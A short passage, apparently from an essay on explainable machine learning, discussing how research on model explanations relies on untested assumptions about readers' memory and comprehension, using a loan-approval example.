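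Newer technical work still relies mostly on assumptions about readers. Koriche and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory but can reason about only four or five interacting variables. In their loan example, it might take six conditions to guarantee approval, while two, on income and debt, might be enough for 98 per cent of the applicants who match them. The shorter explanation is easier to remember, but it would take an experiment to show whether people would understand the model better with it or would forget about the other 2 per cent. Lee and colleagues also leave user studies out of their benchmark.
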